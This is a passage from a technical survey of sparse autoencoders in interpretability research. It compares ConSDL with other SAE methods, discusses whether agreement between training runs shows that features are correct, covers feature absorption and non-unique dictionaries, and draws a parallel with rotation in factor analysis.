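ConSDL then holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on features that are too similar. For each active feature, it finds the most similar of the other features active on the same input. If their cosine similarity $c$ is above a margin $\mu$, the pair adds $(c - \mu)^2$ to the penalty, although the code that Choi and colleagues ran uses a steeper function. ConSDL repeats the whole cycle for every batch.

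On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which included large dictionaries and very unequal feature frequencies. TopK and L1 SAEs failed in many of these settings. ConSDL is therefore the clearest case of a method that works by bringing training closer to a dictionary the data determine. But it doesn't resolve true ties, such as where to place the four vectors on the evenly filled plane.

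Choi and colleagues then compared it with six kinds of SAE on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features and three levels of sparsity. Their seeds changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights, which makes this a stricter test than most earlier ones. The averages over all settings were:

| Method | Matched similarity | Correlation of coefficients | Usable features |
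|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

A feature is usable if it is neither dead nor a near-copy of another feature. MP-SAE builds its code one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature that best fits what remains unexplained.

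According to the abstract, ConSDL improves matched similarity by 17.6% and the correlation of coefficients by 35.9%. Both figures compare it with the average of the six other methods, which Matryoshka in particular lowers. Compared with the best other method on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%. These gains vary by model. On CLIP they are 4.8% and 16.8%, but on Pythia-160M ConSDL is 0.8% below the best other method in matched similarity and only 1.1% above it in coefficient correlation.

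How Choi and colleagues chose settings may explain part of such small differences. For ConSDL and the L1 SAE, they considered several settings near the target sparsity and kept the one with the highest product of matched similarity and usable share. For the TopK types, they used the $k$ that gave the target sparsity.

The iSAE in this comparison is the design of Nelson and colleagues. The main text credits it to Hindupur and colleagues, but the appendix describes signed features with the regularizer at a weight of 0.1, and no five-step encoder. The iSAE's coefficients had the lowest correlation of any method, while Nelson and colleagues had found that the same design made codes more consistent than TopK did. The two studies used different measures, and the later one used dictionaries up to three times as large, but the conflict is still a reason for caution about how far the gains from signed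 features extend.

### How duplicates raise the score

Choi and colleagues also trained versions of ConSDL with parts left out, using 12,288 features. Without refitting, most features died during training on Pythia-160M, and matched similarity was about 0.3.

Leaving out only the similarity penalty raised matched similarity from 0.78 to 0.85 on CLIP and from 0.81 to 0.84 on Pythia-160M. But these dictionaries contained many more near-copies than the full version's did, about 5,600 compared with one on CLIP and about 3,200 compared with none on Pythia-160M.

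Duplicates raise the score because each copy counts as a separate match. Suppose two runs each have four features. Three are copies of one vector that both runs found, and the fourth has a cosine of only 0.2 with its partner. Matched similarity is 0.8, but merging the copies lowers it to 0.6. When Choi and colleagues merged near-copies in the real dictionaries, using a cosine of 0.6 as the cutoff, the scores fell to 0.78 and 0.79, which eliminated the advantage over the full version. MP-SAE's high matched similarity may also be inflated, since about a quarter of its features weren't usable.

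ConSDL also divides concepts more finely than other SAEs. In its largest dictionaries for CLIP, about 9,000 features had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for the L1 SAE. One L1 feature responded to beer-related objects in general, while five similar ConSDL features responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The similarity penalty may contribute to this finer division because it pushes apart features that fire together. Two methods can therefore each be consistent across runs and still divide the same concept differently.

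### What agreement costs

Most of these methods make reconstruction only modestly worse. Signed features raised the squared error by about 7% on Pythia-160M and 8% on DINOv2. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, replacing TopK with an L1 penalty left about 55% more variance unexplained. Choi and colleagues say ConSDL reconstructs about as well as the other methods, although it did not consistently beat the best of them.

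Better reconstruction doesn't ensure that runs agree either. Of Nelson and colleagues' designs, the five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error but is the least consistent across runs.

The methods differ much more in computing time. Nelson and colleagues estimate that their regularizer adds almost none and the five-step encoder adds 10% to 15%. ConSDL takes far longer because it solves a separate problem for every token. With 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 1.05 for TopK. For 500 million tokens, that is nearly an hour and a half instead of nine minutes, not counting the time to run the language model. Applying the finished dictionary took 22 times as long as with TopK, a delay that recurs whenever users analyse new text.

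Nobody has yet shown that the gains hold for large models. The largest of the four models in the ConSDL study has about 160 million parameters, and Choi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the results extend to models with billions. Someone who needs features that recur could instead train ten TopK SAEs with the compute that one ConSDL run takes, and keep the features that most of them share.

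## Whether agreement shows that the features are right

Keeping only the features that most runs share makes sense if recurring features are more likely to be right. On artificial data, a feature is right if it matches a vector used to generate the data. Researchers can then measure recovery, which is the similarity between the learned dictionary and the true one after their features are paired. Nobody can measure recovery for a language model, so researchers often measure agreement between runs instead.

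### What agreement can prove

Suppose two runs and the true dictionary all have the same number of features. If both runs place a feature within 10 degrees of the true one, the two learned vectors are at most 20 degrees apart. Two runs that disagree therefore can't both be right. For a matched similarity of $S$, this limits the average recovery of the two runs:

$$\text{average recovery} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}$$

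At the 0.80 that Song and colleagues reached on Pythia-160M, the limit is 0.95. No similar formula gives a minimum, because both runs can be wrong in the same way. To see this, let both learned vectors $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of $c$ with the true feature, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the directions of their errors. Then

$$a \cdot b = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,(e_a \cdot e_b)$$

The agreement is about $c^2$ if the errors are unrelated, because unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other in a space with many dimensions. If the errors are identical, the agreement is 1 however small $c$ is.

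Song and colleagues call agreement a "practical lower bound" on recovery, based on their artificial data. This often works because, in the formula, agreement is $c^2$ and recovery is $c$, and $c^2$ is never larger than $c$ when $c$ is between 0 and 1. But it works only if the runs make independent errors. When agreement is higher than recovery, the runs must share errors.

They also conclude that an SAE with low agreement is unlikely to have found the true features. A lower bound on recovery can't support this, because actual recovery may be far higher. The limit above supports it, but only for dictionaries of the right size.

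### Tests with known features

In the toy case where TopK SAEs had a recovery of 0.97 and L1 SAEs 0.63, Song and colleagues also compared five runs of each type throughout training. Agreement rose along with recovery and ended at a similar value, so ranking the two types by agreement alone would have given the correct order.

Choi and colleagues tested the link between agreement and recovery much more widely, in the 16 artificial settings where ConSDL recovered the truth almost perfectly. The true dictionaries had 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, and they ran each method with three seeds per setting. Across all methods and settings, the correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes.

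Low agreement also revealed failures that reconstruction partly hid. Choi and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* among the studies in which SAEs failed to recover known features, and their own experiments include clear cases. With 12,288 equally common features, TopK SAEs explained 40% of the variance but scored only 0.18 on recovery, close to the score for random vectors. Agreement between runs was 0.15, so a researcher without the true dictionary would have had good reason to distrust the features.

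These correlations are strong evidence that agreement helps to compare methods, but they are less useful for judging a single dictionary. Much of the correlation comes from the wide range of difficulty, since nearly every method does well in the easiest settings and badly in the hardest. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two numbers are equal. The gap between them can be large, as these results for 3,072 true features show:

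| Method | Feature frequencies | Agreement, vectors | Recovery, vectors | Agreement, codes | Recovery, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | equal | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| TopK | equal | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MP-SAE | equal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| ConSDL | equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L1 penalty | very unequal | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| TopK | very unequal | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
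| MP-SAE | very unequal | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ConSDL | very unequal | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The setup also favoured agreement in three ways. Every SAE had exactly as many features as the true dictionary, none had a sparsity target below the true average of 60 active features, and the true features occurred independently of one another. Real activations probably meet none of these conditions exactly.

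### Right features that don't recur

When SAEs had 80 surplus features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77, which Song and colleagues call selection ambiguity. Suppose two runs each have two vectors for the same true feature, and all four vectors have a cosine of 0.95 with it. The vectors can lean away from the true feature in different directions, so the cosine between a vector from one run and a vector from the other can be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1, even though all four are good matches.

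The surplus vectors lower the average matched similarity, so reappearance probabilities are more useful here. Vectors that represent true features should recur in most runs, while many of the surplus ones should not.

True features can also fail to recur. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the 20 true features that shared a plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. These features were as real as the other 80, and the researchers could partly recover them by clustering the residuals for inputs on which one unstable feature was active. A feature that doesn't recur may therefore point to a real structure that SAEs divide up badly.

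Both scores fall when SAEs have too few features. SAEs with 80 features for 800 true ones had a recovery of 0.75 and an agreement of 0.60. Some of the 0.75 is probably due to chance, because each learned vector could be paired with any of the 800 true ones. If the errors were independent, the formula above would give an agreement of about 0.56, so these runs show little sign of shared errors.

A single SAE can have too much capacity for some subjects and too little for others. In the experiment where common groups of true features received more learned ones, Song and colleagues used ten groups of 80, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The number of learned features $D_i$ for a group with frequency $p_i$ was roughly

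$$D_i = N\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

With $N = 80$, the most common group gets about 38 learned features for its 80 true ones, and the rarest gets one or two. In a larger dictionary, common groups could have more learned features than true ones while rare groups still had too few. The dictionary's average agreement would reflect both problems together.

Similar agreement scores can therefore accompany quite different levels of recovery. In the experiment with surplus features, agreement was 0.77 and recovery was 0.95. In one of Choi and colleagues' settings with unequal frequencies, L1 SAEs had an agreement of 0.75 and a recovery of 0.70.

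### Errors that every run shares

Runs that share a seed agree perfectly, whether or not their features are right. Independent seeds rule out this kind of agreement, but they don't help if a wrong dictionary scores best on the training objective, because better training then brings every run closer to that dictionary.

Suppose half of all activations consist of feature A alone, and the other half of A and B together. Both features have strength 1 and are at right angles. An SAE has two features, no bias and $k = 1$. The true dictionary misses one feature on half the inputs, so its average squared error is 0.5. The only two-feature dictionary with zero error consists of A and the mixture $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$. Every fully trained run learns this dictionary, so agreement is 1, but recovery is 0.85 because the mixture has a cosine of only 0.71 with B.

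This example also shows feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024. When A and B occur together, the mixture represents both, and the feature for A does not fire. If A stood for words that begin with S and B for the word "snake", the S feature would not fire on "snake". Allowing two active features doesn't solve the problem here, because B never occurs without A and both dictionaries then have zero error. An L1 penalty favours the wrong dictionary, since its coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 2 when A and B occur together.

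Song and colleagues mention absorption as one form of inconsistency between runs. That is true if different runs absorb different features, but if the data lead every run to absorb the same ones, agreement stays high and doesn't reveal the absorption.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies a broader version of this error, which arises when an SAE is limited to fewer features per input than the data contain. In the paper's smallest experiment, five features at right angles to each other were each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE that used an average of two features per input learned all five correctly.

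They then set the average to 1.8 and started training from the true dictionary, but the SAE moved away from it. The vectors for the other four features each took on part of the vector for the first feature, which they tended to occur with, but no part of each other. If the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, their vectors took on a negative component of its vector instead. In a language model, a feature for French poetry could likewise contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

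SAEs mix features because mixing lowers the error. In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it whatever the starting weights.

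In the small experiment, the mixing followed the correlations between features, which are the same in every run because they come from the data. Independent runs should therefore share much of the error, although the theorem doesn't prove that they all arrive at the same wrong dictionary. The tests behind the correlation of 0.90 didn't cover this kind of error, because their true features were uncorrelated and no SAE had too low a sparsity target.

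Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that most SAEs in use have too few active features. If they are right, choosing $k$ by agreement could make this problem worse, because in the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features became more common as $k$ fell to 32, the lowest value they compared.

To find the right number, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look inside a single dictionary. They average the absolute cosine over all pairs of its $N$ features:

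$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

Vectors that contain parts of the same features are more similar, so this average should be lowest when there is the least mixing. In the 50-feature experiment, it was lowest at 11 active features. On Gemma-2 2B, the estimated best number of active features coincided with the best results in sparse probing, which tests whether a few SAE features are enough to recognize a known concept. However, the toy features were all at right angles, and true features that are naturally similar could complicate the measure. A regularizer that pushes features apart would also lower the average, whether or not the features were right.

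The direction in which $k$ changes during training also matters. SAEs that began with 20 active features and ended at 11 still learned the true dictionary, while those that began with two and ended at 11 kept many wrong features. A wrong $k$ early in training can therefore leave errors in the dictionary even if the final $k$ is correct.

Codes can share errors even when the vectors are almost perfect. The L1 SAEs in the first row of the table had a vector recovery of 0.98, but their coefficients correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. If their errors had been independent, agreement between runs would have been about 0.69 ($0.83^2$), but it was 0.97. The encoders make nearly the same mistakes because they have nearly the same dictionary and the same penalty.

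MP-SAE is the most striking case of vectors agreeing across runs without recovering the true features. When feature frequencies were very unequal, its vectors had an agreement of 0.56 between two runs, but their recovery was 0.20, barely above the chance level of about 0.14. This may be because all its vectors shared a component. The six most common features are active on every input in this setting, so parts of them could easily end up in most learned vectors. If every vector in both runs had a cosine of 0.75 with one common direction and were otherwise random, every pair would have a cosine of about 0.56. The codes would still differ, and their agreement was in fact only 0.06.

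### Random networks and random dictionaries

Agreement could in principle come from the text or from SAE training, with the language model contributing little. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and SAE settings as for the trained model. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity. On the trained model, a large share of the features was stable over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. On the random model, the stable share was much smaller, and most features were unstable.

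Automatic explanations of the features did not reveal this problem, because even on the random model they could predict well which passages would activate a feature. This can happen because a network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to explain.

The control is good evidence that stable features depend on what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence that a random network has no features for SAEs to find. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a random version may contain more separate directions than a dictionary of 16,384 can hold, and too little capacity would also lower agreement. The control cannot detect errors shared across runs. A mixture of features that results from correlations in the trained model would recur across runs on that model and disappear in the random one, just as a correct feature would.

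Random dictionaries are a second kind of control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with a decoder frozen at random values were only slightly worse than trained ones at preserving the language model's predictions. In sparse probing with five features, SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder scored 3% to 8% lower than trained ones. SAEs with a "soft-frozen" decoder, which training could adjust only slightly, preserved the predictions about as well as fully trained L1 SAEs, and sometimes better.

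If two teams froze their decoders at the same random vectors, their matched similarity would be 1. If they used different random vectors, it would fall to chance level. Comparing runs with independent seeds can therefore detect a random dictionary that would nearly pass tests based on probing and explanations. But if teams used soft-frozen decoders with the same standard starting vectors, they could get both high agreement and good reconstruction even though the vectors would be mostly arbitrary.

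### When agreement becomes the target

In most studies so far, researchers had no strong reason to raise the agreement they measured. If papers had to report agreement, or conferences compared methods by it, researchers would look for ways to raise the score, and some of those ways would not improve the features.

| What raises the score | Why it can mislead | A control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
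| The same starting vectors in every run | Vectors that barely move still match | Independent seeds, and the same training on a random network |
| Near-copies of easy features | Each copy counts as a match | Merging copies before matching |
| Dropping features that don't recur | The average covers fewer features | Equal dictionary size, sparsity and explained variance |
| A component common to all vectors | Unrelated features look similar | Agreement between codes |
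| Stopping training at a peak | The peak may not last | Scores for the whole of training |
| Choosing the best of many settings | Some settings score well by luck | New runs with the chosen setting |
| Too few active features | Runs can share the same mixtures | Artificial data with correlated features |

Some shortcuts to higher agreement are easy. In the main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, deleting the unstable features would raise the expected overlap between two runs from 75% to about 83% without changing the remaining features. This could be sensible for some purposes, but it wouldn't improve what the SAE has learned, as a comparison at equal dictionary size would show.

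The brief peak during training that Liu saw after resetting dead features came at epoch 10, where an epoch is one pass through the data. Ordinary TopK SAEs needed more than 1,000 epochs to level off at a lower agreement score, so anyone who stopped at epoch 10 would report a higher score after much less training. The peak likely occurred because resets often point dead features at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. The network did arithmetic modulo 113 on two numbers from 0 to 112, which gives only 12,769 possible inputs, so independent runs could easily choose the same ones.

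Selection is harder to avoid, because even careful researchers need some way to choose settings. If they choose by agreement, as Song and colleagues did, the chosen setting may have scored well partly by luck. They can correct for this by training new runs with that setting and reporting only those, but agreement among the new runs would not show whether the setting makes runs more likely to make the same error.

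Comparing runs in pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run affects a fifth of the scores. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats the pairs as dependent in its analysis. It also recommends comparing activations on new text and testing features against known ones or in practical tasks. In its experiments, longer training raised the agreement between vectors, but activation agreement and results on tests of what features do lagged behind.

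Shared errors remain the hardest to find on a real model, because more seeds, stricter matching and longer training do not remove them. Finding them requires information from outside the SAEs. For example, a researcher can look for absorption by checking whether the S feature fires on each word in a list of words that begin with S. This works well for spelling, where the right answer is obvious, but much less well for the unfamiliar concepts that people want to use SAEs to find.

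## Whether enforced agreement picks an arbitrary solution

A dictionary can be free of absorption and other errors and still be only one of several that describe the activations equally well. A training method that makes every run return the same dictionary may then be settling a question that has no answer. The objection runs as follows:

1. Several dictionaries describe the activations equally well.
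2. Nothing in the model favours one of them over the others.
3. A training rule that makes runs agree must therefore choose by a criterion foreign to the model.
4. The canonical dictionary that results is a convention, and agreement on it is no evidence about the model.

The conclusion follows if the other statements are true, but they may be true of some features and false of others.

The objection reflects a broader doubt that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what one wants to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes the assumption that it does, and discusses explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different models. But this doesn't make every choice of dictionary arbitrary, because one dictionary could still be best for researchers who share an aim and the same limits on size and sparsity.

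### Features depend on the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2. It stitches the SAEs together by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. If an added feature lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

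Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to lower the smaller SAE's error if the feature had no counterpart there with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no such counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 cut the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. The 1,536-feature SAE's error was 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so the missing features explain roughly half of the difference.

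Leask and colleagues then tested whether features of a large SAE can be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the 49,152-feature SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 vectors and used about four of them to reconstruct each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein became a sum of vectors for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. These breakdowns are only partial, however, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

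Their example of coloured shapes shows why a larger dictionary may combine concepts. Suppose every activation is the sum of one of three colour vectors and one of three shape vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Six features can reconstruct every activation with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active at a time. An L1 penalty favours the nine because the coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 2.

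This is good evidence that an SAE's features depend on a size that the researcher chooses. It is weaker evidence that several dictionaries are equally good. The SAEs with 6,144 and 98,304 features both had about 44 active features per token, but the larger one's error was 30% lower, so it is better by the usual measures. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Making those runs agree completely would change little, and the features would still depend on dictionary size.

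### Concepts that form curves

Concepts with a continuous range of values give a more direct reason to expect several equally good dictionaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, the year or the temperature. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. For example, the days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation from one value towards another changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

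An SAE can represent a curve with a small group of features that span the space around it and are active together in varying proportions, or it can tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. Neither solution is unique, because several sets of vectors can span the same space and the boundaries between stretches can go in different places. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different starting weights "may yield different but equally valid decompositions".

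The SAEs trained on Llama mixed the two approaches. Reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the curve had dimensions, and the features covered overlapping stretches. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years ending in the same digit, while others carried information about the decade.

This is a plausible source of ties, but sliding features along a simple curve would hardly affect measured agreement. If two runs each place 12 features evenly around a circle, every feature in one run is within 15 degrees of a feature in the other, which gives a cosine of at least about 0.97. Features could fall below the usual cutoff of 0.7 only if each run placed fewer than four on the circle. The low overlaps that Paulo and Belrose measured therefore require an additional cause, such as concepts that take up many dimensions or runs that each mix the same curve with different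 concepts.

A curve also doesn't have to produce a tie between solutions. The days of the week form a loop, but there are only seven of them, so seven features that each point at one day will usually reconstruct them better than seven that point halfway between days.

### How much of a dictionary is a free choice

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the training loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Local optima can differ in quality, so one dictionary could still be best.

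Gerasimov and colleagues found that some selections of features are better than others. They pooled the features from several GPT-2 runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. Then they built new SAEs of the usual size from the most likely features, the least likely ones or a random selection, and trained each briefly. The SAE built from the most likely features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The one built from the least likely features remained much worse, and the random selection was in between.

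Features that recur across runs also reconstruct the activations better, so choosing them isn't purely a convention. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the SAE of recurring features further, some of its features moved towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that a good dictionary needs some directions that differ between runs.

About half of the features in one set of GPT-2 SAEs recurred in nearly every run, even though the runs were not trained to agree. The objection that enforced agreement picks an arbitrary solution is weak for these features, since enforcing agreement would mostly keep what training finds anyway. The objection is more serious for unstable features, where runs cover largely the same space with different vectors.

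### Whether the model's later computation can decide

Dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well may still differ in how well they describe what the model does next. In the evenly filled plane, with four features at right angles, suppose the next layer has one neuron that measures how far an activation extends in the direction of 20 degrees and outputs zero if the result is negative. If one feature points at 20 degrees, only that feature affects its output. If the features point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, all four affect it on some inputs. The model's computation therefore gives a reason to prefer the first dictionary, although the activations don't favour either.

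*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) turns this idea into a training rule. It trains one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and rewards them when each input feature affects only a few output features. The researcher still chooses to prefer few connections, but the model's weights determine which features have few connections. If a layer had neurons for directions spread evenly around the plane, this rule would also leave a tie.

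*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the similar theoretical point that more access to a system can help identify directions that reconstruction alone leaves undetermined. For example, if a function is a sum of parts that each vary along only one direction, one can recover those directions under certain conditions by querying the function at chosen inputs.

An earlier experiment tested what happens when SAEs learn from the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced GPT-2's activations at layer 6 with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Their fullest training loss was

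$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \sum_i z_i + \beta \sum_{m > 6} \big\|\hat a^{(m)} - a^{(m)}\big\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the model's predicted probabilities $\hat y$ differ from the original predictions $y$. The second is the L1 penalty. The third compares the activations $\hat a^{(m)}$ at each later layer with the original ones $a^{(m)}$. They also trained SAEs without the third term and ordinary SAEs that reconstruct layer 6, then compared three SAEs with similar effects on the model's predictions:

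| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in prediction loss | Similar features with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Yes |
| Model's output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | No |
| Output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Yes |

SAEs trained only to match the model's output learned features that differed more between seeds. Later layers can turn quite different activations into the same prediction, and these SAEs changed the later activations much more than the other SAEs did. So matching the output doesn't pick out one dictionary, at least with this training method.

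Also matching the later activations restored the agreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, gives a general reason for this. An explanation that answers every question about a model correctly also answers any subset of those questions correctly, so asking fewer questions can let in more explanations but cannot rule any out.

However, the ordinary SAEs also agreed across seeds, so the experiment doesn't show that later activations can determine which dictionary to choose when several reconstruct layer 6 equally well. Testing that would require comparing the errors of two such dictionaries at later layers. The experiment does show that the model's computation can help determine which information should get features. Braun and colleagues found a direction that ordinary SAEs reproduced faithfully, although it had little effect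 on the model's predictions. The SAE trained on the output and later activations mostly did not reproduce it.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough experiments on a model always leave a single explanation. They used networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

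They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly by themselves, and found 85. Then they looked for interpretations of each circuit that treat its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and fit its activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behave like the formulas' intermediate steps. To test a group, they replaced its values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicts. This is a stricter test because it intervenes on the network, but 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each formula.

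Larger networks had many more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer had five neurons instead of two. Training one network on several tasks lowered this number, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring simpler explanations didn't single one out either.

These results are strong evidence that many explanations can pass even causal tests, but they don't transfer directly to SAEs. XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, whereas a dictionary has to fit activations from up to billions of tokens. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

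Later papers find a similar problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether circuits made of SAE features show the same ambiguity. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some add up to nearly the same output. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether an explanation is unique may therefore depend on the input as well as the model.

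### What each rule takes for granted

If neither the activations nor the later computation breaks a tie, the training rule has to. On the evenly filled plane, one laboratory's rule could point the first feature along the axis of neuron 1, and every run would return the same four features. Another laboratory's rule could point the first feature halfway between the axes of neurons 1 and 2. Each laboratory's runs would agree perfectly with one another, but that agreement would reveal nothing new about the plane.

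Practical rules are less obviously arbitrary, but they also rest on assumptions. Ordering features by frequency or by contribution to reconstruction assumes that the chosen measure is the right one. The order also depends on the training text as well as the model, so training on more French would move French features forward and could change which broad features come first.

A penalty on large weights makes sense only if the scale of each neuron is meaningful. If a researcher rescales the neurons to equal variance before training, weights that were small may become large. The same penalty can then lead to different features, even though the model hasn't changed.

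Rules that keep features close to the data assume that concepts sometimes occur nearly alone. In the coloured-shapes example, every activation contains both a colour and a shape, so no weighted average of activations points exactly along "blue". The closest one is the average of all blue objects, which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true "blue" vector because it also contains a bit of every shape.

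Changing the training data can bring in information from the model itself. Cho and colleagues (2025), as described by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that text from outside sources may be unlike the text a model was trained on, and report that SAEs trained on text the model generated agreed more across seeds. Training on generated text favours features that matter for the text the model generates, but perhaps not those that matter for unusual text it is given.

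One can also fine-tune the language model around a fixed SAE, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can make the model's activations sparse combinations of the SAE's features. If those features are also far enough apart, each activation can be written as only one such combination. The features then describe the fine-tuned model well, but this doesn't show that they were the right ones for the original model.

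The objection doesn't apply where a method increases agreement by finding a dictionary that the data determine, as ConSDL did on artificial data.

### A precedent in factor analysis

Psychologists have long faced the same problem in factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many test scores by a few unobserved factors. Each test has a loading on each factor, which says how strongly the score depends on it. If $\Lambda$ is the matrix of loadings and the factors are uncorrelated, the part of the correlations that the factors explain is $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$. For any rotation $Q$,

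$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^{\top} = \Lambda Q Q^{\top} \Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda \Lambda^{\top}$$

so the rotated factors fit the correlations exactly as well. Suppose four tests have these loadings before and after a rotation by 45 degrees:

| Test | Verbal ability | Numerical ability | General ability | Words versus numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
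| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Algebra | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

The first two columns describe people by two separate abilities. The last two describe the same people by one general ability and a leaning towards words or numbers. Both descriptions predict a correlation of 0.68 between vocabulary and reading, and 0.32 between vocabulary and arithmetic.

Researchers usually choose a rotation by a rule. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, makes the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible, so that each factor has some large loadings and some near zero. Here it produces one factor for verbal ability and one for numerical ability. Everyone who applies varimax to these scores will get the same two factors, but their agreement is no evidence against a general ability.

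Still, a preference for simple factors can be more than a convention. Correlations can't determine the rotation, but the full distribution of the scores can if the factors are independent and clearly non-normal. Independent component analysis, a later method, relies on this. Sparsity can likewise determine the solution for SAEs when each activation combines only a few directions.

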